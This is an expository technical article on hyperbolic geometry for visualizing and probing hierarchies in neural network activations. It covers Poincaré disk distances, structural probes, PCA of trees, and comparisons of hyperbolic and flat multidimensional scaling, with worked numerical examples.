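# Hyperbolic visualization and dimensionality reduction of neural representations

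## Hierarchies, activations and the hyperbolic disk

Hyperbolic visualization is a family of methods for drawing high-dimensional data in a curved space instead of a flat one. Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature, so the amount of space around any point grows exponentially with distance, much as the number of branches on a tree grows with distance from the trunk. Biologists use hyperbolic maps to lay out developing cells, and machine-learning researchers use them for the vectors inside neural networks. Much of the interest goes back to Nickel and Kiela's *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (2017), which placed the nouns of WordNet, a large lexical database, in hyperbolic space and preserved their hierarchy with far fewer dimensions than flat space needed.

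Sentences, taxonomies and computer programs have a tree-like structure, but a neural network represents them as lists of numbers. A suitable map of those numbers might make the tree visible. However, it is hard to tell whether a tree on the map was already in the numbers or was introduced by the mapping.

### Activations and trees

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, called an activation, for each input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or a piece of one). In BERT-large, a language model that Google released in 2018, each activation has 1,024 numbers, so each layer turns a ten-token sentence into a new set of ten points in a 1,024-dimensional space.

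A hierarchy arranges items in a tree, from a general root to specific leaves. The tree distance between two items is the number of edges on the path between them, and an item's depth is its tree distance from the root. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrates both with the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The word *store* is next to *was* in the sentence, but four edges from it in the parse tree, which joins words by grammatical dependence. *Chef* is only one edge from *was*, because it was the chef who had run out of food. Since *was* is the root, these distances are also the depths of the two words.

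Activations hold such a hierarchy, in the sense most of this research uses, if the geometry of the points reproduces the tree's distances and depths: items a few edges apart lie close together, items many edges apart lie far apart, and some measurable quantity, often a length, increases with depth. Hewitt and Manning (2019) note in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* that the distances alone are enough to rebuild the tree, because any two nodes at distance 1 must be neighbours. However, the rebuilt tree has no root, so depth is needed to tell parent from child.

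### PCA, probes and maps

Data with 1,024 dimensions can't be plotted directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight line along which the points vary most, then the line at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The analyst keeps the first few of these directions. PCA doesn't use any information about a tree, so a hierarchy appears in the plot only if it accounts for a good share of the variance.

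A linear probe, by contrast, requires labeled data. It is a small linear model that researchers train to predict a property, such as depth, from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Hewitt and Manning learn a matrix B such that, for two words with activations h₁ and h₂, the squared length ‖B(h₁ − h₂)‖² approximates their tree distance. (They found that squared lengths fit better than plain ones.) For depth, they learn a separate B such that ‖Bh‖² approximates a word's depth in the tree. They train on sentences with known parse trees and test on others. Success shows that such a probe can extract the tree from the activations, but not that the network learned the tree as such or uses it.

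An algorithm makes a two-dimensional map by adjusting a layout until points that were neighbours in the original space are neighbours on the page. The usual flat examples are t-SNE and UMAP, neither of which needs labels. Klimovskaia, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2020) introduced a hyperbolic alternative in *Poincaré maps for analyzing complex hierarchies in single-cell data*. They object that t-SNE does not preserve the relationships between clusters, and that a complicated tree may have no faithful layout in the flat plane for UMAP to find.

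In practice, researchers combine these tools. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, had language models trace paths between nodes of small binary trees and collected the activations at the node names in the answers. They used PCA to reduce these to ten dimensions, which kept about 90 per cent of the variance in most layers, then trained linear probes for tree distance and depth. Their two-dimensional plot shows the first two principal components of the subspace the probes identified. It looks like an ordinary PCA plot, but the tree's labels helped determine the plane. Dawes and colleagues also report that the probes did better with more than ten components, so the PCA step discarded some of the signal.

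### Why a tree runs out of room

A tree whose root has three neighbours and whose other nodes each have two children has 3 × 2^(ℓ−1) nodes at depth ℓ, a special case of the count given by Nickel and Kiela. That makes three nodes at depth 1 and 1,536 at depth 10. Suppose the tree is drawn in a flat plane with the root in the middle and each level on a circle whose radius r equals its depth. Each circle has circumference 2πr, so each node has about 2.1 units of the circle at depth 1 and about 0.04 at depth 10. Nodes on quite different branches end up almost touching. Larger outer circles would make space, but they would also lengthen the outer edges, and distances on the page would no longer match distances in the tree.

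In a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, the circumference of a circle is 2π sinh r, which grows roughly as e^r. The circle of radius 10 is about 69,200 units long, so each of the 1,536 nodes has about 45 units. A tree with more branching may need longer edges, because the circumference must grow faster than the number of nodes, but it needs no extra dimensions. *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018) states the general result that any tree fits into the hyperbolic plane with arbitrarily little distortion of its distances, while flat space offers no such guarantee in any number of dimensions.

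### The Poincaré disk

To draw an infinite hyperbolic plane on a finite page, something has to give. The Poincaré disk keeps angles true and gives up lengths. The plane fills the inside of a disk of radius 1, and the rim stands for points infinitely far away. *Neural Embeddings of Graphs in Hyperbolic Space* (2017) illustrates the effect with tiles of equal hyperbolic area, which shrink towards nothing as they near the rim. In more than two dimensions the disk becomes the Poincaré ball. For curvature −1, the distance between points x and y is

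d(x, y) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)) ),

where ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of x, its Euclidean radius on the page. The two factors in the denominator shrink to zero at the rim, which is why distances there grow without limit. Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Neural Networks*, write the local stretch as 2/(1 − ‖x‖²). A tiny step on the page counts double at the centre, about 10.5 times its drawn length at radius 0.9 and about 100 times at 0.99.

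*Coresets for Continuous k-Center in Hyperbolic Space* (2026) gives the simplified formula for distance from the centre, 2 artanh ‖x‖. This distance is the hyperbolic radius, which people usually read as depth. Points drawn at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 have hyperbolic radii of 1.10, 2.94 and 5.29, so the thin ring between 0.9 and 0.99 spans more than twice as much depth as the region from the centre to 0.5.

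For two points at the same radius and in perpendicular directions from the centre, we can compare the shortest path between them with the path through the centre.

| Euclidean radius of both points | Hyperbolic radius | Shortest path | Path through the centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.68 | 2.20 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 5.20 | 5.89 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 5.29 | 9.89 | 10.59 | 0.93 |

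For two points at the same radius and 90° apart, the direct distance on flat paper is always 0.71 times the distance through the centre. In the hyperbolic disk this ratio climbs towards 1 as the points move outward, because the direct route is at most about 0.69 shorter. The shortest path therefore bends towards the centre, along an arc of a circle that meets the rim at right angles. De Sa and colleagues compare this with a tree, where the only path between siblings goes through their parent. The ratio also approaches 1 for points separated by a much smaller angle, if they are far enough out.

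### Curvature and the exponential map

The numbers so far assume curvature −1. For a general curvature −c the ball has radius 1/√c, and the distance formula, as *Continuous Hierarchical Representations with Poincaré Variational Auto-Encoders* (2019) writes it, becomes

d(x, y) = (1/√c) arcosh( 1 + 2c‖x − y‖² / ((1 − c‖x‖²)(1 − c‖y‖²)) ).

As c goes to 0 the ball grows to fill all of flat space and the distance tends to 2‖x − y‖, the ordinary distance up to a constant factor. (Conventions vary. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models*, write the curvature as −1/r², so that a large r means a nearly flat space.)

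When c is lowered to 0.01, the two points at radius 0.9 are 2.56 apart, against 3.61 through the centre, and the ratio returns to 0.71. The points are still in the same place on the page, but the tree-like bending has almost disappeared. The amount of bending depends on √c multiplied by the points' distance from the centre. Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, calculate that local distances differ from flat ones by 10 per cent only when this product reaches about 0.84, with distance measured in the coordinates of the Lorentz model, another description of the same space. A researcher can therefore work in a nominally hyperbolic space and get almost exactly the same results as in a flat one.

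Activations are ordinary vectors, many of them far longer than 1, so they need converting before they can enter the ball. The exponential map at the origin does this. In the form that Ganea and colleagues give, it sends a vector v to

exp₀(v) = tanh(√c‖v‖) · v / (√c‖v‖).

The exponential map at the origin keeps a vector's direction and shrinks its length to fit inside the ball. A vector of length L lands at hyperbolic radius 2L, so vectors of length 1 and 3 land at hyperbolic radii 2 and 6. At c = 1, their Euclidean radii are 0.76 and 0.995. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) reduces the dimension of BERT's activations with a learned linear map, then uses the exponential map with c = 1 to place the results in the ball. Because a vector's length determines its radius, vectors that are long for reasons unrelated to a hierarchy will still look deep in it.

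### The free choice of centre

A viewer naturally takes the middle of the disk for the root and the rim for the leaves. Yet no point of hyperbolic space is special, any more than a point of an endless flat plane is. A hyperbolic translation can move any chosen point to the centre and carry all the others along without changing a single distance between them. Klimovskaia and colleagues give the formula: to move the centre to v, send each point x to

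((1 + 2⟨v, x⟩ + ‖x‖²) v + (1 − ‖v‖²) x) / (1 + 2⟨v, x⟩ + ‖v‖²‖x‖²),

where ⟨v, x⟩ is the ordinary dot product. To bring a point p to the centre, set v = −p.

With A at the centre of the disk, B at (0.9, 0) and C at (0, 0.9), A looks like a root with two children at hyperbolic radius 2.94. Translating B to the centre moves A to (−0.9, 0), at radius 2.94, and C to about (−0.98, 0.10), at radius 5.20. The picture now suggests a chain with B as the root, A as its child and C as its grandchild, although all three pairwise distances are unchanged. As with an unrooted tree, the distances show that A lies between B and C but don't determine which of the three is the root.

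Nickel and Kiela argued that general concepts settle near the origin when an algorithm fits only distances. Suzuki, Takahama and Onoda (2019) object in *Hyperbolic Disk Embeddings for Directed Acyclic Graphs* that shifting every point together leaves the fitting error unchanged, so only the starting positions decide which node ends up nearest the centre. The objection is mathematically correct, but starting positions are not arbitrary in practice. Nickel and Kiela start with all points very close to the origin, and from there an item close to many others may well stay near the middle while the rest spread out. Klimovskaia and colleagues observe that tendency in their maps, but add that the most central point need not be the root.

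Their remedy is to translate a known root to the centre and measure depth from there, so the depths depend on which root is chosen. In data on early blood development in mice, they rejected the starting population used in an earlier analysis and chose another cell by inspecting the map. The resulting ordering of cells in time agreed better with the known stages of the experiment, which are information from outside the map. *Bayesian Hyperbolic Multidimensional Scaling* (2022) likewise advises re-centring on the root before interpreting distances to the origin. A statistical assumption that favours positions near the origin can also fix the map's position, as can a probe trained on known depths, since its radius has to match those depths. Without some such constraint, hyperbolic radius measures distance from an arbitrary centre.

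Dawes and colleagues found a related asymmetry in flat probes. When they trained probes on shallow trees and tested them on deeper ones, the probes generalized well for tree distance but only weakly for depth. They suggest that depth needs a stable reference to the root, whereas distance can be read from the relative positions of nearby nodes.

### Two readings of the same picture

When a network's activations are mapped into the disk and form branches spreading from a centre, the branches may already have been present in the activations. This is plausible even for a network that uses only Euclidean vectors, because distances among such vectors can still follow a tree-like pattern. In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) look for this pattern without drawing a map. They take four activations, split them into two pairs in each of the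 three possible ways, and for each split add the distance within one pair to the distance within the other. In a perfect tree the two largest sums are equal, so the gap between them measures the departure from a tree. They warn that a tree-like score does not prove that the model stores an explicit tree.

The method may also have produced the branches. The disk has a centre that resembles a root and ample space near the rim whatever the data, and a probe trained on tree labels is fitted to recover a tree. Kim and colleagues, working with vision-language models trained in hyperbolic space from the start, caution that an apparent hierarchy does not by itself show that hyperbolic geometry encodes it. The hierarchy could be real without the curvature helping to represent it. A single picture cannot distinguish these cases. That takes comparisons, such as running the same method on data with no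 hierarchy, or on the same activations with the curvature set to zero.

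## What a flat plot or a linear probe can miss, in theory

Arguments for hyperbolic methods often conflate three claims: that a two-dimensional flat plot loses a hierarchy, that a linear probe loses it, and that Euclidean space cannot represent it at all. We can check each claim by hand for one small tree, and the results differ.

### A tree with eight leaves

A binary tree whose root has two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren (the leaves) has 14 edges. We can place this tree in a 14-dimensional flat space by putting the root at the origin and giving each edge its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others. Each node's position is the sum of the edge vectors on the path from the root, so each leaf is the sum of three vectors.

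The leaves are numbered 1 to 8 from left to right. Leaves 1 and 2 share a parent, so their vectors differ only in the last step. That difference consists of two perpendicular unit steps, so by Pythagoras its squared length is 2, which is also their tree distance. Leaves 1 and 3 are four perpendicular steps apart, and leaves 1 and 5 are six apart. Squared Euclidean distance equals tree distance for every pair, so this flat space represents the tree's distances exactly.

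The principal components of these points follow from their dot products. The dot product of two leaves is the number of edges shared by their paths from the root. For leaf 1, that is 3 with itself, 2 with leaf 2, 1 with each of leaves 3 and 4, and 0 with the rest. Each split in the tree can be written as a pattern with +1 for the leaves on one side, −1 for the leaves on the other and 0 for any leaf outside the split. Multiplying the matrix of dot products by this pattern gives the same pattern scaled by a constant, so the pattern is an eigenvector. The constant is its eigenvalue, which measures the spread of the points along that component.

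| Split | Number of splits | Calculation for leaf 1 | Eigenvalue of each | Combined share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (1–4 against 5–8) | 1 | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 − 0 | 7 | 41% |
| Second level (such as 1–2 against 3–4) | 2 | 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 | 3 | 35% |
| Leaf pairs (such as 1 against 2) | 4 | 3 − 2 | 1 | 24% |

The seven patterns are perpendicular to one another and each adds up to zero, so centring the data doesn't change them. It removes only an eighth pattern, in which every leaf has the same value. The eigenvalues therefore add up to 7 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 17.

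A plot of the first two components keeps 7 + 3 of the 17 units of variance, or 59 per cent. Its horizontal axis is the top split. Its vertical axis could be either of the two second-level splits or any mixture of them, because they tie for the second-largest variance. If PCA returns the left-hand split, the plot has three dots: one for leaves 1 and 2, one for leaves 3 and 4, and one for all four leaves of the right half. An equal mixture gives four dots at the corners of a rectangle, which looks more like two independent yes-or-no properties than like a tree. In every case, both members of each leaf pair land on the same spot, so the plot doesn't show the lowest level of the tree.

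The first two components keep a smaller share of the variance when the tree is deeper. By the same calculation, the eigenvalue for a split with 2^h leaves below it is 2^h − 1. For a tree with ten levels and 1,024 leaves, the first two components keep 1,534 of 9,217 units of variance, about 17 per cent.

### What a linear probe recovers

A linear probe can also use directions with little variance. In the example, it can keep all seven components, and the squared distances between the leaves then exactly equal the tree distances. The whole tree is linearly encoded, although the plot shows only its upper part.

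The structural probe of Hewitt and Manning is a search for such a set of directions. Its matrix B is the one that minimizes

(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |,

summed over all the training sentences, where d_T(i, j) is the tree distance between words i and j in a sentence of n words. The number of rows in B sets the number of dimensions the probe may use. To turn the predicted distances back into a tree, the researchers join the words with the shortest total length of links. On BERT-large this placed up to 82.5 per cent of the edges correctly. Simply joining each word to the next scored 48.9 per cent, and a probe on a randomly initialized network scored 59.8. Accuracy stopped improving once B had 64 or 128 rows, so the syntax occupied a small part of the 1,024 dimensions but far more than two.

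The probe's linear map can move eight points that span seven dimensions into any arrangement in those dimensions, including one that matches an invented tree. Fitting eight leaves with a learned B would therefore not show that the representation encodes their tree. (In the worked example, the distances are right before any stretching, so no map needs to be learned.) Hewitt and Manning guard against such spurious fits by using a single B for every sentence, including the test sentences.

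Activations also encode much more than the hierarchy. Suppose each of the eight leaves occurs in many contexts, and two properties of the context, unrelated to the tree, vary more than the top split. The first two principal components will then capture those two properties, and the plot will not show the tree. A probe can still recover every distance in the tree by ignoring both directions.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar experiment to warn neuroscientists about PCA. A small network learned to classify its inputs by two features, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear, and it generalized perfectly on both. In the layer just before the output, the linear feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the nonlinear one only around 5 per cent, and the top components showed clear clusters only for the linear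 feature. Yet the network's last step was a linear classifier that read both features from that layer. Part of the difference in variance came from the order of learning, since it narrowed when the network learned the nonlinear feature first. Neither feature was a hierarchy, but a plot of the top components could easily miss fine distinctions low in a tree in the same way.

A linear probe can miss some structure. Suppose a network marks leaf 1 by giving two coordinates the same sign, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and leaf 2 by giving them opposite signs, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No linear map can bring each leaf's two points together while keeping the leaves apart. A hyperbolic probe would not automatically help, because the usual version also begins with a linear map, and the exponential map that follows keeps (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on opposite sides of the centre.

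### Squared and plain distances

The eight-leaf construction works for any tree. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, prove that a tree with n nodes fits exactly into n − 1 flat dimensions if squared distance stands for tree distance. Their proof is the argument above, in which a path of m edges becomes m perpendicular unit steps whose sum has squared length m. This may explain why Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances fit better. Squaring a given set of distances doesn't change which pairs are closest, so the resulting tree is the same, but it does affect whether the distances can match the tree distances exactly.

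A tree that branches can't be placed in flat space so that the plain distances between points equal the distances in the tree. Coenen and colleagues give the example of a root with three children, each 1 from the root and 2 from one another. The root must lie halfway between the first and second children, and also halfway between the first and third. The second and third children must then occupy the same point, although they should be 2 apart.

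Flat space can still reproduce the distances between leaves in the eight-leaf tree. If the steps have lengths √10 at the top, √6 in the middle and √2 at the bottom, the plain distances between leaves are exactly 2, 4 and 6. But the distances to inner nodes are wrong. A leaf is 1.41 from its parent instead of 1, and 4.24 from the root instead of 3. This error matters for a parse tree, in which every word is a node, and much less for species or image classes that all sit at the bottom of a balanced taxonomy.

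Even with the inner nodes included, the minimum distortion from embedding a tree in flat space grows extremely slowly with the tree's size if any number of dimensions is allowed. The survey *Finite metric spaces* gives an upper bound proportional to √(log log n) for any tree with n nodes, and *Trees and Markov convexity* (2007) cites the matching lower bound for complete binary trees. Weber, Zaheer and colleagues (2020) state in *Robust large-margin learning in hyperbolic space* that trees require distortion of order log n in any number of dimensions, which contradicts the upper bound and makes flat space look much worse than it is.

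A network also does not need a separate dimension for every edge. Coenen and colleagues point out that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so if each edge of a tree is a random step, the squared distances between nodes are approximately proportional to their distances in the tree. For Gaussian steps in d dimensions, the typical relative error in the squared distance is √(2/d), or about 4 per cent in the 1,024 dimensions of BERT-large. Coenen and colleagues suggest such embeddings as an alternative to hyperbolic ones.

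BERT matches this ideal only roughly. After applying the structural probe, Coenen and colleagues found average squared edge lengths from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation, rather than the ideal 1. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses the possibility that the step between two words encodes the relation itself, such as an adjective modifying a noun. If the step encoded only the relation, two adjectives modifying the same noun would be at the same point, so the step would also need some component specific to the word.

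### Perpendicular steps in language models

The meanings of words also provide evidence for a similar geometry. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that making a text more about animals should not change whether the animal is a mammal or a bird. They derive from a formal version of this requirement that the vector for a parent concept is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent, though not to the child itself. The vector for "mammal" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular step, as with a node and its parent in the eight-leaf tree.

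Park and colleagues tested this on hundreds of WordNet concepts in the language models Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B and found cosines close to 0, as predicted. The vectors came from the unembedding layer, which holds one fixed vector for each token the model can output, so they are not activations in the sense used here. They report no connection to hyperbolic geometry in the models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the linear approach to intermediate layers and to names that span several tokens.

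In high dimensions, however, vectors are often nearly perpendicular by chance. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that Park and colleagues first whiten the vectors, which removes correlations between coordinates, and that nearly everything is perpendicular afterwards. Nonsense categories with members such as "toaster" and "penguin" gave similar plots, and so did replacing the trained vectors with random ones. A control experiment by Park and colleagues partly answers this objection. They estimated each concept from its own random 70 per cent of the words. The cosine stayed near 0 with the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 when they shuffled the vectors among the words. The plots alone are weak evidence, but the shuffled comparison does point to structure in the vectors.

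*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) traces that structure to the tendency of words close together in WordNet to occur near each other in text. If co-occurrence falls steadily with tree distance in a binary tree, the components that separate branches must run from coarse to fine, with ties between splits at the same level. The eigenvalues 7, 3, 3 and 1 follow this order. In an example with living things, the first component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Across many binary trees sampled from WordNet, vectors from both Gemma 2B and word2vec, an older word-embedding method, matched the predicted components much better than shuffled data did. Vectors calculated from the co-occurrence model alone also reproduced the near-right angles between parents and steps.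 On this account, the vectors do contain a hierarchy, but it can arise without a special mechanism for storing trees.

Here too, the steps are only approximately perpendicular. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72 between parent and child, close to the 0.71 between the upper two levels of inner nodes in the eight-leaf tree. But the steps from a parent to two of its children had a cosine of about −0.30, compared with 0 in the ideal tree, so siblings lie somewhat farther apart than exact tree distances would put them.

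### Where hyperbolic space should help

Hyperbolic space has the clearest advantage in two or three dimensions. *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* (Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues, 2003) proves that some trees with n nodes have distortion of order √n in the flat plane, compared with √(log log n) when the number of dimensions is unlimited. Most of the distortion in flat maps of trees therefore comes from using so few dimensions.

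The eight-leaf tree can be drawn in a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1 with every edge 3 units long and the three edges at each inner node below the root 120° apart. Dividing the plain distances by 3 gives exactly 1 between parent and child, as required, 1.90 between sibling leaves (target 2), about 3.7 between leaves that share only a grandparent (target 4), and about 5.6 across the root (target 6). Each bend shortens a path by roughly 0.29 units before the division, almost regardless of edge length, so longer edges make the relative error as small as desired. Plain distances in two hyperbolic dimensions can therefore approximate the tree distances that required squared distances in 14 flat dimensions.

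A hyperbolic map can preserve a distance that is too small to see in print. On a disk with a radius of 10 centimetres, the two leaves of a pair appear less than a millimetre apart, near the rim. A viewer who moves the centre towards them will see them separate, but on a fixed page they merge almost as completely as in the PCA plot. Edges of length 1 spread the leaves out well, but they put some pairs 2.75 apart that should be 4 apart.

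Hyperbolic space should also help with deep hierarchies, but depth requires more numerical precision. De Sa and colleagues calculate that storing a hyperbolic distance of d takes about d bits, so the precision needed grows in proportion to the longest path. Their two-dimensional layout of WordNet recovered almost every node's neighbours but needed nearly 500 bits per number. Using ten dimensions reduced this to 32 bits. Long chains with few branches are therefore poorly suited to hyperbolic space.

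Hyperbolic space has an advantage in principle for fitting unsquared distances, but this doesn't explain every reported gain. For instance, the probe in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* also fits squared distances, and its advantage over the flat probe is largest when both have few dimensions.

If a hyperbolic map separates leaves 1 and 2 and a two-component PCA plot does not, curvature may not be the reason, because a flat layout that can place the eight points anywhere on the page can separate them too. For a claim about what the activations contain, the natural comparison is often with a flat method that has more dimensions, given the same labels if the hyperbolic method uses any. To test whether curvature saves dimensions, the hyperbolic method should be compared with a flat version that has the same number of dimensions and the same training, so that only the curvature differs.

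## Hyperbolic maps tested on data with a known hierarchy

In theory, a hyperbolic plane has room for any tree, but an algorithm still has to find the layout. Researchers have tested three families of method on data whose tree is known in advance. Hyperbolic multidimensional scaling starts from a table of distances, HoroPCA from points already in hyperbolic space, and Poincaré maps from ordinary vectors, such as measurements of a cell's genes or, potentially, a network's activations.

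### Fitting points to a table of distances

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) takes a table of distances between items and looks for points whose mutual distances match it. The usual measure of mismatch is stress. If dᵢⱼ is the distance in the table and δᵢⱼ the distance between points i and j on the map, then

stress = √( Σ (dᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² ),

summed over all pairs. A perfect fit has a stress of 0. Many papers also report the average distortion, which is the mean of |dᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ| / dᵢⱼ, so that an error of 1 matters more for a short distance than for a long one. The flat and hyperbolic versions of MDS differ only in the formula for δᵢⱼ.

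Cvetkovski and Crovella (2016), in *Multidimensional Scaling in the Poincaré Disk*, minimize a weighted sum of squared relative errors by steepest descent. At each step, they find the direction that reduces the error fastest for each point, then move the point that way along a hyperbolic straight line, which keeps it inside the disk. They leave pairs with no measured distance out of the sum.

The h-MDS method of De Sa and colleagues needs no such search if the table really does come from points in hyperbolic space. It uses the Lorentz model, in which each point has ordinary coordinates x and one extra coordinate x₀ = √(1 + ‖x‖²), and distances (at curvature −1) satisfy

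cosh d(x, y) = x₀y₀ − x·y.

The right-hand side contains only products of coordinates, so taking cosh of every entry in the table gives a matrix Y = uuᵀ − XXᵀ, where u lists the extra coordinates and the rows of X are the unknown positions. Some translation of the points makes Xᵀu = 0, and translations don't change distances, so we can assume that Xᵀu = 0. Then u is an eigenvector of Y with a positive eigenvalue, and all the other nonzero eigenvalues are negative. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value, are the columns of X. For a two-dimensional map, the analyst keeps only the two most negative eigenvalues. Dividing each x by 1 + √(1 + ‖x‖²) converts the positions to the Poincaré disk.

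A small example is the tree with a root and three children, which has no exact flat layout. After the cosh step, its distances of 1 and 2 become 1.54 and 3.76, with 1 on the diagonal, and the eigenvalues are 9.38, 0.15, −2.76 and −2.76. Distances between hyperbolic points would give only one positive eigenvalue, so the 0.15 indicates that no exact hyperbolic layout exists either. The layout built from the two negative eigenvalues has the root at the centre and the children in a triangle around it. The children are exactly 2 apart, but the root is 1.11 from each of them instead of 1.

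Classical flat MDS draws the same triangle with the root 1.15 from each child, so the curvature has barely helped. If we multiply the table by 3 before the hyperbolic fit and divide the map's distances by 3 afterwards, the distance from root to child falls to 1.05, whereas the same rescaling would leave a flat map unchanged. The scale of the input therefore matters a good deal in hyperbolic MDS, and a user who leaves it at an arbitrary value may get a nearly flat map without noticing.

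### How much better than flat scaling?

De Sa and colleagues tested h-MDS on graphs, measuring the distance between two nodes as the number of edges on the shortest path. For each method they tried six sizes from 2 to 200 dimensions and kept the best result. On a balanced tree with 40 nodes, h-MDS had an average distortion of 0.077, against 0.496 for classical flat MDS. On an evolutionary tree of mosses with 344 nodes, the distortions were 0.039 for h-MDS and 0.746 for flat MDS.

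These large gaps are weaker evidence against flat space than they seem. Flat MDS got every node's immediate neighbours right in both trees. By this measure h-MDS did worse on the moss tree, with a mean average precision of 0.675 out of 1, because ordinary floating-point numbers were not precise enough (a 512-bit version scored 1). The flat method also had to fit plain tree distances, which suit it badly. Flat space can match the square roots of those distances exactly, so classical MDS would have reproduced the 40-node tree perfectly in 39 dimensions if it had been given them.

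A large advantage for h-MDS over flat MDS doesn't show that the data form a tree. One of the graphs, which links related diseases, has 516 nodes and 1,188 edges, more than twice as many edges as a tree of that size. De Sa and colleagues classify it as dense rather than tree-like, yet the distortion fell from 0.595 with flat MDS to 0.111 with h-MDS. On a denser network of physicists who had written papers together, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.546 and 0.530.

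### Estimating the curvature

*Bayesian Hyperbolic Multidimensional Scaling* treats each measured distance as the true hyperbolic distance plus random error. It samples many layouts that fit the data about equally well, which shows how uncertain each point's position is. The authors choose the curvature −κ by fitting the data at different values of κ and keeping the value with the lowest stress.

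The comparison is unusually well matched because it includes a flat version of the same Bayesian method, also in two dimensions. The table gives the stress of each fit. Hydra is a hyperbolic method that, like h-MDS, applies cosh and then an eigendecomposition.

| Data | Items | κ | Classical flat MDS | Bayesian flat MDS | Hydra | Bayesian hyperbolic MDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club friendships | 34 | 1 (set by hand) | 0.285 | 0.205 | 0.211 | 0.178 |
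| Evolutionary tree of mosses | 344 | 0.14 | 0.248 | 0.160 | 0.209 | 0.041 |
| PhD advisers and students | 1,025 | 0.55 | 0.386 | 0.228 | 0.203 | 0.147 |
| WordNet mammals | 1,141 | 2.06 | 0.493 | 0.272 | 0.128 | 0.080 |

The hyperbolic fit is best in every row, and on the moss tree its stress is a quarter of the flat fit's. This is good evidence that curvature helps a two-dimensional map reproduce tree distances. But the algorithm matters too. For the WordNet mammals, using a flat method that also minimizes stress closes more than half of the gap between classical flat MDS and Bayesian hyperbolic MDS.

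On the moss tree, hydra did worse than the Bayesian flat fit, probably because of the cosh step. Since cosh grows exponentially, a small error in a distance of 10 changes the matrix about 3,000 times as much as the same error in a distance of 2. The eigendecomposition is exact for perfect hyperbolic data, but with imperfect data it mostly fits the longest distances. The hydraPlus method starts from hydra's layout and reduces the stress directly, which lowers it from 0.209 to 0.041 for the mosses.

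The value of κ means little without the units of distance, because doubling every distance in the table divides the best κ by four. Distance in all four datasets is the number of edges, so we can convert κ into the length that an edge would have at curvature −1, which is √κ. This length is 1.44 for the mammals and 0.37 for the mosses. In theory, a tree with more branches at each node needs longer edges, so we would expect longer edges for the mammals if WordNet categories often have many members while evolutionary trees mostly split in two.

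A positive κ is weak evidence of a hierarchy. A κ close to 0 gives an almost flat map, so the best hyperbolic fit can't have a higher stress than the best flat fit, and almost any irregularity in the data could let the extra parameter lower the stress slightly. The karate club is a social network rather than a tree, and its stress still fell from 0.205 to 0.178. The size of the improvement is more informative than its existence, but to judge the size we would need to know how much the stress falls for null data, meaning data built to contain no hierarchy.

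*Bayesian Hyperbolic Multidimensional Scaling* tests its method on simulated points, all drawn from hyperbolic space, with noise added to the distances between them. The method recovered the original distances, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the true distances about 95 per cent of the time. The points came from a single bell-shaped cloud around the centre, without any planted parents and children. The paper calls such data tree-like because of the geometry, but the simulations test whether the method recovers distances, not whether it recovers a particular tree.

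One application in the same article more closely resembles the study of activations. It uses gene measurements from 5,372 human samples, with ordinary Euclidean distances between long vectors. The authors fixed κ at 1, tried different scales for the distances and reached a stress of 0.046 in five dimensions. They chose hyperbolic space because an earlier study had described gene expression as hyperbolic. They report no flat fit for this dataset, so the low stress could simply mean that five dimensions are enough.

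### Larger datasets and a map of smells

Most versions of hyperbolic MDS compare every pair of points, which is slow for large datasets. In *Multiscale Hyperbolic Embedding for Cell Hierarchies in Large-Scale Bioinformatics Data*, Yao, Praturu and Sharpee (2025) reduce this work by dividing the points into clusters and adjusting the positions of individual points while the cluster centres stay fixed. They report that their method, MuH-MDS, is a thousand times faster, and they use it to map more than 80,000 cells from embryos of the roundworm *C. elegans*. It ordered these cells by developmental time better than UMAP did. UMAP uses flat space, but its objective also concentrates on near neighbours, so the improvement may come from fitting all distances rather than from the curvature. A flat MDS of the same cells would be a fairer comparison. There is no mention of null data in the summary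 of the results.

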